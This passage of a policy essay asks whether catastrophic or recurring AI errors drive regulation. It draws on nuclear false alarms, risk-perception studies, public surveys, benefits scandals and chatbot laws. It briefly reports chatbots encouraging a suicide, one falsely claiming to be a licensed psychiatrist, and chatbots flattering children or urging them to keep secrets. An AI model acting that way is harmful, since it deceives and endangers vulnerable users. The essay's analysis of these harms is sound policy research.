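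Alarms are also more dangerous in a crisis. At a rate of five serious alarms a year, a 30-day crisis would have an average of 0.4 alarms. If officers and leaders had a 1 in 10 chance of fatally misjudging an alarm during the crisis, the risk for that month would be 4 percent, four times the risk over 20 calm years. The formula would still give a fair upper estimate if 1 in 10,000 were the true average across calm and crisis periods, but nearly all experience with alarms comes from calm periods.

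There are reasons to expect worse judgement in a crisis. According to a study by Bruce Blair that Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis, intelligence would already point towards an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence. The 1983 alarm came only three weeks after the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. One country's false alarm can also alarm the other. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and start a chain reaction, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

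### Can organisations prevent such accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents cannot be designed out. He called a system complex if its parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled if one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. In a system that is both, he expected small failures to combine into large ones sooner or later, and he warned that extra safety devices can give failures new ways to combine. The false alarm of June 1980 fits this account well. The messages that sent bomber crews to their aircraft existed only to check the lines. That night, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the procedure was already under way.

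Researchers who studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, were more optimistic. They found that these organisations keep accidents rare through constant training, backups for important tasks, and a habit of letting whoever understands a problem best decide, whatever their rank. Hart and Goldwater took a similar view of the 1980 alarms, writing that "the total system worked properly" because people caught the machines' errors.

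GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, was less reassured. It testified in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and that fixing the 46-cent chip and the lax test procedures had cost over $16 million. GAO also found that false alarms continued after the repairs. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who treated the alarms as normal accidents in Perrow's sense, thought officials blamed chips and individual mistakes because they were reluctant to admit that parts of the command system were badly designed.

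The absence of a disaster can't settle this disagreement. If each of the 147 possible threats that officers evaluated in 1979 and early 1980 had carried a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, there would still have been a 23 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them. Petrov's case fits neither side's view well. He went against procedure, so his organisation deserves little credit, but he also had enough time to think, which Perrow's account would not predict.

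### One model in many institutions

The missile alarms spread because several command posts relied on one source. In November 1979, the system automatically sent the false warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, according to a memorandum for the president held by the National Security Archive. Institutions that buy the same AI model similarly depend on one source.

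Suppose 1,000 hospitals each face a 1 percent chance a year that their diagnostic model develops a serious fault. If they use separate models whose faults are unrelated, about ten hospitals will have a fault in a typical year, and there is almost no chance that 100 will. If they all use the same model, nothing goes wrong in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year the model fails in every hospital. The average is ten hospitals a year either way. A regulator who weights each event by N^a, where N is now the number of hospitals affected and a = 1.2, would give the shared model about four times as much weight as the separate models.

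Sharing a model also removes second opinions. Imagine that each of five banks wrongly refuses one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one good applicant in 100,000 is refused by all five. If they share a model, all five refuse the same one in ten. The total number of wrong refusals is the same, but an applicant wrongly refused by one bank can no longer get credit from another.

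Sharing a model has advantages, since the maker of a widely used model can afford to test it more thoroughly and can repair every copy at once. In the hospital example, better testing would have to cut the yearly chance of a fault from 1 percent to about 0.25 percent to make up for the extra weight. A fault that occurs everywhere is not necessarily a catastrophe. A fault in a shared translation program could reach a hundred million people and do little damage, while the harm in the hospitals would depend on whether doctors could still work without the model.

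### Harms that wear institutions down

Errors can also do lasting damage when they occur faster than people can correct them. Suppose an appeals office can correct 1,000 wrong benefit decisions a month. The office keeps up if the software makes 900 a month, but if it makes 1,100, the backlog grows by 100 a month and reaches 6,000 families after five years. The office then no longer works as a remedy, even though no single error is worse than before.

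In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argued that damage of this general kind could eventually threaten civilisation. She called a risk decisive if a large, abrupt event, such as a superintelligence escaping control, would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A risk is accumulative if a series of smaller disruptions would weaken society until some trigger caused a collapse from which it couldn't recover. In her scenario, set in 2040, years of deepfakes, hacked devices, mass surveillance and job losses have left people distrustful and markets fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments too divided to organise a response drift into wars.

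Kasirzadeh claims that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but the trigger in this scenario, a simultaneous attack on power grids across three continents, would be a catastrophe even for a healthy one. She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity ending, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. But Covid-19 is at least as good an example of resilience, since American courts and insurers kept working through it.

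It is easier to accept the more modest claim that accumulated harm makes other disasters more likely or harder to handle. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) made this claim in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They took the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. It means a situation that may not threaten humanity directly but raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or weakens the response to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. The effects of AI they listed include an arms race that discourages cooperation and caution, and the growing power of technology companies over governments. In 2021, for example, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site during a dispute over a law that would have made it pay for news.

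If system A's errors also doubled system B's yearly chance of disaster, from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, they would add ten expected deaths a year, as many as A causes directly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described how such effects could arise but didn't estimate how large they would be, so there is no evidence that any real system has an effect that large. In some of their examples, such as state surveillance, the AI works as its owners intend, and making it more accurate could make the problem worse.

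Kasirzadeh proposes that governments control advanced AI centrally, as they do nuclear materials, and also set up a network of sector regulators who share data on accumulating harm. If she is right, some rules on recurring errors also guard against catastrophe, so it makes little sense to ask whether governments should address recurring errors or catastrophe first.

### Small harms that nobody can undo

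A harm can be small in scale and still be irreversible. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recount that Nick Bostrom classified risks by who is affected and how severely each person is affected. Replacing severity with irreversibility gives four kinds of harm.

| | People can undo it or compensate for it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| One person or a few | A wrong tax demand that the tax office refunds | A weapon kills a farmer it mistook for a soldier, or a chatbot encourages a suicide |
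| Very many people | Card payments stop nationwide for an afternoon | A nuclear war |

The argument from severity gives a clear answer only for the comparison between the wrong tax demand and the nuclear war. Whether one wrongful death is more severe than an afternoon without card payments for 50 million people depends on how much weight irreversibility gets against scale. Most people would surely say the death is worse, so they must care about more than scale. Harm can also be partly reversible. The Dutch tax administration could repay the families it wrongly accused of fraud, but not give them back the years they had spent in poverty.

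A government cannot undo the farmer's death, but it can withdraw the weapon before it kills a second farmer. After a nuclear war, there may be no government left to learn from the mistake. Even after the farmer's death, the government may fail to withdraw the weapon, particularly if nobody reports the death or investigators blame the operator.

### What remains of the distinction

"Catastrophic" and "local" therefore describe outcomes better than they describe systems. A faulty chip can cause an hour's confusion on a quiet night and might cause a war in a crisis. The best way to distinguish the two kinds of harm is by whether a society can still correct the cause after the first instance. That supports comparing AI in nuclear command and control with software that assigns benefits, since a government can repair the benefits software after its first mistakes but may never get the chance after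 a nuclear mistake.

Autonomous weapons are a less clear test. Each mistaken killing is small in scale and irreversible, but a mistaken attack could also start a war between two states, and a government that limits these weapons may be responding to either danger. Near misses are ambiguous too. Investigators can count them and trace their causes, as they can with recurring errors, but the public fears them because they could have been disasters. A law passed after a near miss supports the argument from severity only if the record shows that lawmakers were responding to the possible disaster rather than to the fault investigators found.

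## What the public fears and what it wants regulated

In a democracy, voters could make premise 2 true. If they fear catastrophes more than everyday errors, and want stricter rules on whatever they fear most, politicians have a reason to adopt those rules. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what makes a hazard frightening, and more recent surveys have measured which rules people want on AI. The early psychological findings fit premise 2 better than the survey results do.

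### How psychologists measured dread

Far more people die in car crashes than from nuclear power, yet nuclear power often feels more dangerous. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tried to explain such differences by asking members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the method almost unchanged 35 years later and describe it in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

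1. Each participant scores the hazards for either risk or benefit. The lowest item gets a 10 and the others get scores in proportion, so a hazard that seems twice as risky gets a 20.
2. Participants say whether each risk is acceptable at its present level. If it isn't, they say how many times safer the activity would have to be. The instructions explain that an unacceptable risk calls for serious action, such as legislation.
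3. Participants rate every hazard on nine traits, using seven-point scales. They say, for example, whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether skill can protect them, and whether the hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers.
4. The researchers average the ratings and run a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding traits that rise and fall together and replacing each group of them with a single score.

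In a 1978 study, two scores, dread and unfamiliarity, captured most of the differences between hazards. Dread was high for hazards that seemed catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. Unfamiliarity was high for hazards that were new, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Later studies broadened dread to include lack of control and an unfair split of risks and benefits. In *Perception of Risk* (Science, 1987), Slovic reported that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risk reduced and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it. If that holds generally, premise 2 is at least a fair description of citizens.

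Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans online in August 2013 and kept the 75 who had paid attention to the instructions. They reproduced much of the original result. The order of the hazards by perceived risk was nearly the same as in 1978 (a rank correlation of 0.83), and the nine traits again reduced to two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread accounted for 37 percent of the variation in the ratings, up from 21 percent.

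But the link between fear and the wish for action was much weaker in 2013 than in 1978. In 1978, the riskier a hazard seemed, the more people wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero with 30 hazards. The ratings of six hazards illustrate how weak the link had become.

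| Hazard | Kills many at once (1 to 7) | Gut-level dread (1 to 7) | Perceived risk | How many times safer it should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.97 | 5.28 | 64 | 2.5 |
| Commercial aviation | 6.00 | 4.49 | 34 | 0.7 |
| Handguns | 4.04 | 4.36 | 77 | 1.1 |
| Motor vehicles | 4.10 | 2.56 | 50 | 7.9 |
| Police work | 3.15 | 3.22 | 54 | 12.4 |
| Bicycles | 2.33 | 1.61 | 20 | 1.6 |

A figure below 1 in the last column means that participants would have accepted more risk than there was. This was true of commercial aviation, which ranked second on dread of the 30 hazards. One explanation is that participants were judging changes from the present level. Airlines already work under very strict safety rules, so people may be content because regulators have already acted on their fear. That would be consistent with premise 2. It can't explain handguns, which had the highest perceived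 risk on the list but which participants thought acceptable more or less as they were.

The sample was small, and its members agreed much less about the necessary reductions than the League's members had in 1978. Disagreement makes averages noisy and weakens correlations between them. I would therefore conclude from this replication only that fear's effect on the wish for regulation is less dependable than the 1978 study suggested, not that fear has no effect.

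Dread is also broader than severity. The 2013 measure of dread included lack of control and involuntary exposure, and even a small harm can have both traits. For example, a family whose benefits depend on a fraud-scoring program did not choose the program and cannot control it. Applied to AI, the dread studies predict that demand for rules will be strongest for uses such as nuclear command and autonomous weapons, moderate for software that governments impose on people, and weakest for chatbots that people choose to use.

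### Numbers, names and odds

Other findings in the psychology of risk give less support to an argument from severity. For example, people respond weakly to the number of victims. In 1993 the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people respond to human deaths in the same way, a warning about a million deaths from AI will win little more support than a warning about a thousand. People are more sensitive to numbers when they see them side by side, but voters seldom see hazards compared that way.

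People can also respond more strongly to one named victim than to statistics about many. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid participants $5 to fill in a questionnaire, then invited them to give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the effect of Rokia's story. If people respond to AI harm in the same way, one family's loss will do more to bring about regulation than a forecast of disaster.

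Internet searches fit that prediction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the one-sentence statement of May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine, a teenager. People who search for "AI regulation" don't necessarily want it, and other news may have contributed. But the dread studies would have ranked chatbots near the bottom for dread, because people use them by choice.

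Neglect of probability gives more support to the argument from severity. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible loss. People would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. For an electric shock, the amounts were $7 and $10. When an outcome arouses strong feeling, people seem to care much more about whether it could happen than about how likely it is. If so, a government could no longer use low odds as an excuse for leaving a dreaded use of AI alone.

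A severe harm can lead people to neglect its probability only if they picture it vividly enough to feel something. The Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed did not neglect probability, since they thought extinction would have to be much more likely before it deserved top priority. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that an AI takeover is too unlike anything people have experienced for them to picture it this way. They contrast it with *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected opinion and policy. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the Second World War. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, a harm that resembles something people remember can move the public more than a worse harm without precedent, so AI in a nuclear warning system may frighten people more than superintelligence does.

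### How people rate the risks of AI

People recognise that the catastrophic risks of AI are severe. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks. The risks ranged from bias and loss of privacy to terrorist weapons and the collapse of civilisation. Both groups thought the existential risks were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more harmful if they happened. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did, and more of them wanted AI development to slow down.

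So when the public gives catastrophe a low priority, it is probably because people doubt it will happen, not because they fail to see how bad it would be. As in the Challenger dispute, agreement about severity does not settle the matter. The expert results need some caution, because only 1.5 percent of the 8,000 conference authors emailed took part. The survey also included just one general question about the right pace of development and one about who should manage the risks. In answer to the second, more than half of both groups chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs, but no question covered which of the 18 risks most needed rules.

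*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to linking fear with regulation. It analyses a survey of 1,099 American adults from the summer of 2023. Respondents used seven-point scales to say whether AI was likely to cause extinction and whether it might harm them personally, other people in the country, or future generations. The researchers averaged the four answers into a measure of perceived risk, then tested how well it predicted support for slowing AI down and for banning its most advanced forms, after controlling for trust, politics, age and other characteristics.

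Perceived risk was the best predictor of support for both a slowdown and bans. A person one standard deviation above average in perceived risk was about half a standard deviation above average in support for a slowdown, and 0.59 above average in support for bans. People who trusted government more also supported both measures more, though these effects were much smaller (0.16 and 0.12), while people who trusted AI systems more supported both less. Trust in the companies reduced support for a slowdown but had no clear effect on support for bans once the researchers controlled for perceived risk.

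These results fit the older idea that people want rules on what they fear, at least in comparisons between people rather than between hazards. They don't show that severity is what people fear, because the measure combines extinction with personal harm, and the answers were too closely related to separate easily. On average, respondents leaned slightly against the statement that AI was likely to cause extinction (3.86, where 4 is neutral) but leaned towards banning AI smarter than humans (4.66). Some may have wanted the ban because even an unlikely extinction is worth preventing, which is the reasoning in premise 2. Others may have wanted it to protect their jobs. A survey taken at one time also can't rule out that people who already disliked AI gave pessimistic answers to every question.

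### A contest between messages

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which dangers might move people to act. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, a method called maximum difference scaling. A message scores above zero if people picked it as most compelling more often than as least compelling, and zero if the two were equal. Each person saw each message about three times, for a total of roughly 3,500 showings per message.

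The method forces people to choose. On an ordinary rating scale, someone can call every danger very important, and many people do. But the scores are only relative, so some message has to come last, even if all 18 would have persuaded people to sign a petition.

The jobs theme did best, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. It ranked worst or second-worst in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

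The theme with the worst possible outcome ranked last, which counts against the argument from severity. But present harms didn't consistently outrank catastrophes, since inequality and mental health both scored below weapons of mass destruction. Without one message, written as a short story about a chatbot therapist, the mental health theme would have scored about zero. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded sentence can change a theme's position, so the top of the ranking is more reliable than the lower half.

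Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which had already published research on how to engage the public on AI, and the paper's stated aim is to mobilise people for stronger rules. The researchers accept that AI could cause human extinction and want a better way to win support for preventing it. This gives them a good reason to find out which messages work, but they also wrote the messages and had argued beforehand that warnings of extinction would fail. I think the result is credible, though a test by researchers who weren't campaigning would be stronger evidence.

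Even a perfect test of this kind would measure how persuasive a message is rather than which policies people want. Someone may find a message about jobs the most compelling and still think a ban on AI in nuclear command matters more than any rule on hiring. A persuasive theme may also lead people to look for solutions outside politics. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to those jobs with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

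### Which rules people prefer

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about how AI should be regulated (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers set these features at random, so if people choose proposals with one feature more often than proposals with its opposite, the feature itself must be the reason. The advantage of this design, called a conjoint experiment, over a plain question is that respondents have to trade one good thing for another.

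People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44 percent, a difference of 12 percentage points. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong.

Each respondent judged proposals for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, so the experiment is also a rough test of premise 2. The preference for safety was about the same in all three areas, whereas it should have been strongest in warfare if severity made people want stricter rules. Severity may still have affected who people thought should make the rules. In warfare they clearly preferred governments to firms and favoured international rules more strongly, while in the workplace they had no clear preference between the two. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute the preference for international rules to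 the fact that wars cross borders, which is at least as plausible an explanation as severity.

The test is rough because "warfare" covers many uses of AI that could never cause a catastrophe, and because respondents read about the military benefits of AI as well as its dangers. Some may also have thought better weapons would make them safer. An experiment comparing AI in nuclear command with AI in welfare offices, for example, would test the argument more fairly.

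The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally, which is consistent with the findings of Bullock and colleagues. It was weaker among people with higher incomes, more education and managerial or professional jobs. Officials tend to come from that group, so governments may be less cautious than the people they represent. Respondents in China and the United States, the countries whose agreement would matter most for an international limit, were the least enthusiastic about international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

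*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, with increases from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and no AI catastrophe occurred. The researchers can't rule out other causes, but the timing suggests that officials may want to regulate a technology once they and their voters have seen it at work, even without a disaster.

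The policies these officials favoured dealt mostly with ordinary harms. Eighty percent wanted stricter data privacy rules, 72 percent wanted rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, and 55 percent wanted stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions. They were less certain about international dangers. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the probability of a war between great powers. This may be because county and town officials have to worry about police cameras but don't negotiate arms treaties. Defence ministers may think differently.

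### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

If warnings of catastrophe made people forget everyday errors, rules on those errors would come later for lack of attention, and the argument from severity would be partly self-fulfilling. Many critics, including Nature in a June 2023 editorial, have complained of such a distraction. The complaint can mean that people who hear about extinction worry less about bias or job losses, or that institutions such as parliaments and research funders spend their limited time and money on the wrong danger. Evidence against the claim about individuals does little to refute the claim about institutions.

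In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about individuals in a series of online experiments. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. The total sample was 10,800, according to an announcement by Hoes quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements, not substitutes*. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

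That is good evidence against the claim about individuals, though a person can easily become more worried about one danger without becoming less worried about another. Crowding out is more likely when people have to divide scarce resources, but even then, Coleman and colleagues' question about the death of a city barely changed how people divided them.

The claim about institutions is harder to test. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke it down into four supposed effects of talk about extinction:

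- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate the debate while they argue for regulating themselves;
- it helps companies steer discussion towards the future;
- it turns legislators towards dangers that do not yet exist.

They found little evidence for any of these. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. On legislation, they pointed out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as larger dangers.

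Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter of March 2023, so he has a stake in the answer. His examples are real, but they show only that work on present harms continued. There might have been more of it without the talk of extinction, and nobody can observe that alternative directly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people's tendency to treat AI as human, takes a similar view of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. It treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

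The institutional claim remains possible but unproven until someone finds a particular decision that supports it, such as a committee dropping a bill on hiring software to make time for one on superintelligence. The California example also creates a problem for the argument from severity, because the rules on a frequent, limited harm passed while the rule on catastrophe failed. Newsom said that the catastrophe bill could burden companies and hold back innovation, and that it overlooked dangers from smaller models, but he did not dispute that a catastrophe would be harmful.

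### Support without salience

People in all seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed agreed that AI requires regulation, and even the less popular types of proposal got ratings above the middle of the scale. Yet few people think of AI as one of the main problems facing their country. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

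The difference matters because agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, whereas a politician who regulates a powerful industry can expect it to resist. Suppose 70 of every 100 voters favour a rule on advanced AI and 30 oppose it. If only one of the 70 would change their vote over it, but three of the 30 would, a politician who passes the rule has a net loss of two votes even though most voters support it. Firms that expect to lose money are more likely than ordinary voters to care that much, and they can also pay for lobbying and campaigns. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that elites and institutions largely determine the outcome when the public gives an issue little attention.

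In various polls, about 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, similar to the shares concerned about its effects on jobs (57 percent) and relationships (60 percent). But the messages about jobs and children did far better than those about extinction, probably because people could connect jobs and children with their own lives.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns on these everyday concerns will create demand for rules that also reduce the largest risks. This could happen if a law made companies test every advanced model before release, whatever the danger. But a government can respond to worried parents with an age limit for chatbots, and to worried workers with money for retraining, and leave the most dangerous uses of AI unchanged.

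## How recurring errors lead to rules

The rival claim is that recurring errors do more than possible catastrophes to make governments regulate. This depends on voters who may fight hard over a lost benefit or a child's death, even if they rank AI low among national problems, and on the institutions that take up their cases.

### From a complaint to a law

Journalists and ombudsmen can count the victims of recurring errors. Lawyers can sue under existing laws, since rules on discrimination, consumer fraud and data protection mostly apply whether a person or a program made the decision. A regulator with staff and powers often already exists. A legislator who proposes a remedy can say how to measure its success, for instance by counting incorrect debts a year later. Someone who wants to limit a technology that has never caused a disaster can't measure success this way.

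Other features of the same errors slow rules down. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups with small individual stakes often lose to small groups with large ones. If a scoring program costs 10,000 people $300 each, they lose $3 million in total, but none of them will pay a lawyer $5,000 to get $300 back. If a rule against the program would cost ten firms $200,000 each, they would lose less in total, $2 million, but each would have good reason to hire a lobbyist. The firms also know what they stand to lose, whereas many of the people the rule would protect don't know they are at risk. An official who has seen 50 complaints a week for years may also come to regard them as a normal part of running a large system.

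### Benefits

The Dutch tax administration began using a self-learning program in 2013 to choose which childcare benefit claims to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the program gave higher risk scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens. Officials who found even a small mistake in a claim could demand a whole year's benefit back, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The national ombudsman criticised the administration in 2017, and journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL reported on the case in 2018. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020. The government promised €30,000 to each wronged family, and in January 2021 the cabinet resigned.

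In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million under existing privacy rules for unlawful and discriminatory use of applicants' nationality. The fine came eight years after the program came into use, and it only moved money from one part of the state to another. The European Union's AI Act contains the strictest new duties for benefits software, but legislators have postponed them until December 2027.

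In Australia, a simpler program made a similar mistake on a larger scale. The Robodebt scheme, which the government piloted in 2015 and expanded in 2016, spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. If a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then had no income and claimed benefits in the second, the program would assume that the student had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight and treat some of the benefits as a debt.

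Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using the method. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful, and in 2020 the government agreed to refund the money. The judge who approved the settlement of a class action in 2021 put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. That is roughly A$4,000 each, a serious loss for a poor household but less than the cost of a Federal Court case. The government could have counted the debts at any time, but it stopped only when a test case forced it to. A royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in July 2023, eight years after the pilot.

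### Chatbots and the deaths of minors

Legislators moved faster on chatbots. In 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after forming a relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. According to Built In, his mother, Megan Garcia, testified at several hearings for a California bill on companion chatbots, which can keep up a human-like relationship over many conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, less than two years after the boy's death.

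The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know are minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, a count legislators did not have when they passed the law.

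Hours after signing, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. It would have kept chatbots away from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations. Eleven months later, on 10 September 2026, he signed another strict law, which lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the Californian teenager who died in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His mother, Maria, brought a photograph of him to the event, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). OpenAI, which his parents have sued over his death, publicly supported the bill.

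According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, Adam's Law replaces the 2025 duties towards minors with much heavier ones. Operators that admit children must assess the risks before they release a new chatbot. By default, they must limit a child to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. They must also pay for independent audits, with the first generally due by January 2029. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue over actual harm. Most of the duties start on 1 July 2027.

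New York also passed two laws. Its first companion law, in force since November 2025, requires suicide protocols and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards For AI Companions Are Now In Effect*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second on 28 October 2026. It will forbid chatbots from telling children that they are real people, flattering them or encouraging them to keep secrets (Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $25,000 per violation and mentions similar laws in Georgia, Oregon and Washington.

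State attorneys general have relied on older laws. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker under the state's consumer protection and data laws, as WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) reports. Pennsylvania sued under its medical practice law because a Character.AI chatbot had told a state investigator that it was a licensed psychiatrist (Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*). *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that on 14 October eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts.

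On the same day, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of Character.AI's maker. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* explains that they wanted any buyer to deal with the dangers to children and the sensitive conversations the company had stored. Fines are of limited use against a bankrupt company, so conditions on the sale may protect children better. All these cases support one part of the rival claim, that officials can act on a harm that has already happened without waiting for an AI law.

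### Hiring and firing

Job applicants seldom learn that a program rejected them. One found out after applying twice to iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, with different dates of birth. The company offered an interview only for the application with the later date of birth. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, found that the software had rejected more than 200 people because of their age. The company paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle the case. Without the second application, people outside the company might never have known that its software was rejecting applicants because of their age.

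California's first bill on automated management tools, *Senate Bill No. 7* (California Legislature, 2025), dates from December 2024. Both chambers passed it in September 2025, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, in February 2026, and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. McNerney's office argued that the tools had led to people being fired by mistake, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. ITPro also cites an OECD survey in which 90 percent of American managers said they had at least one such tool, though that figure doesn't show how often the tools make mistakes.

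The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person must check the output against other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews, and the employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot confirm. The employer must then tell the worker in writing that it relied on the system. If the worker can show that a system played a part, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules. These duties make errors visible to the people they harm, which should make it easier for them to complain and for others to count the complaints.

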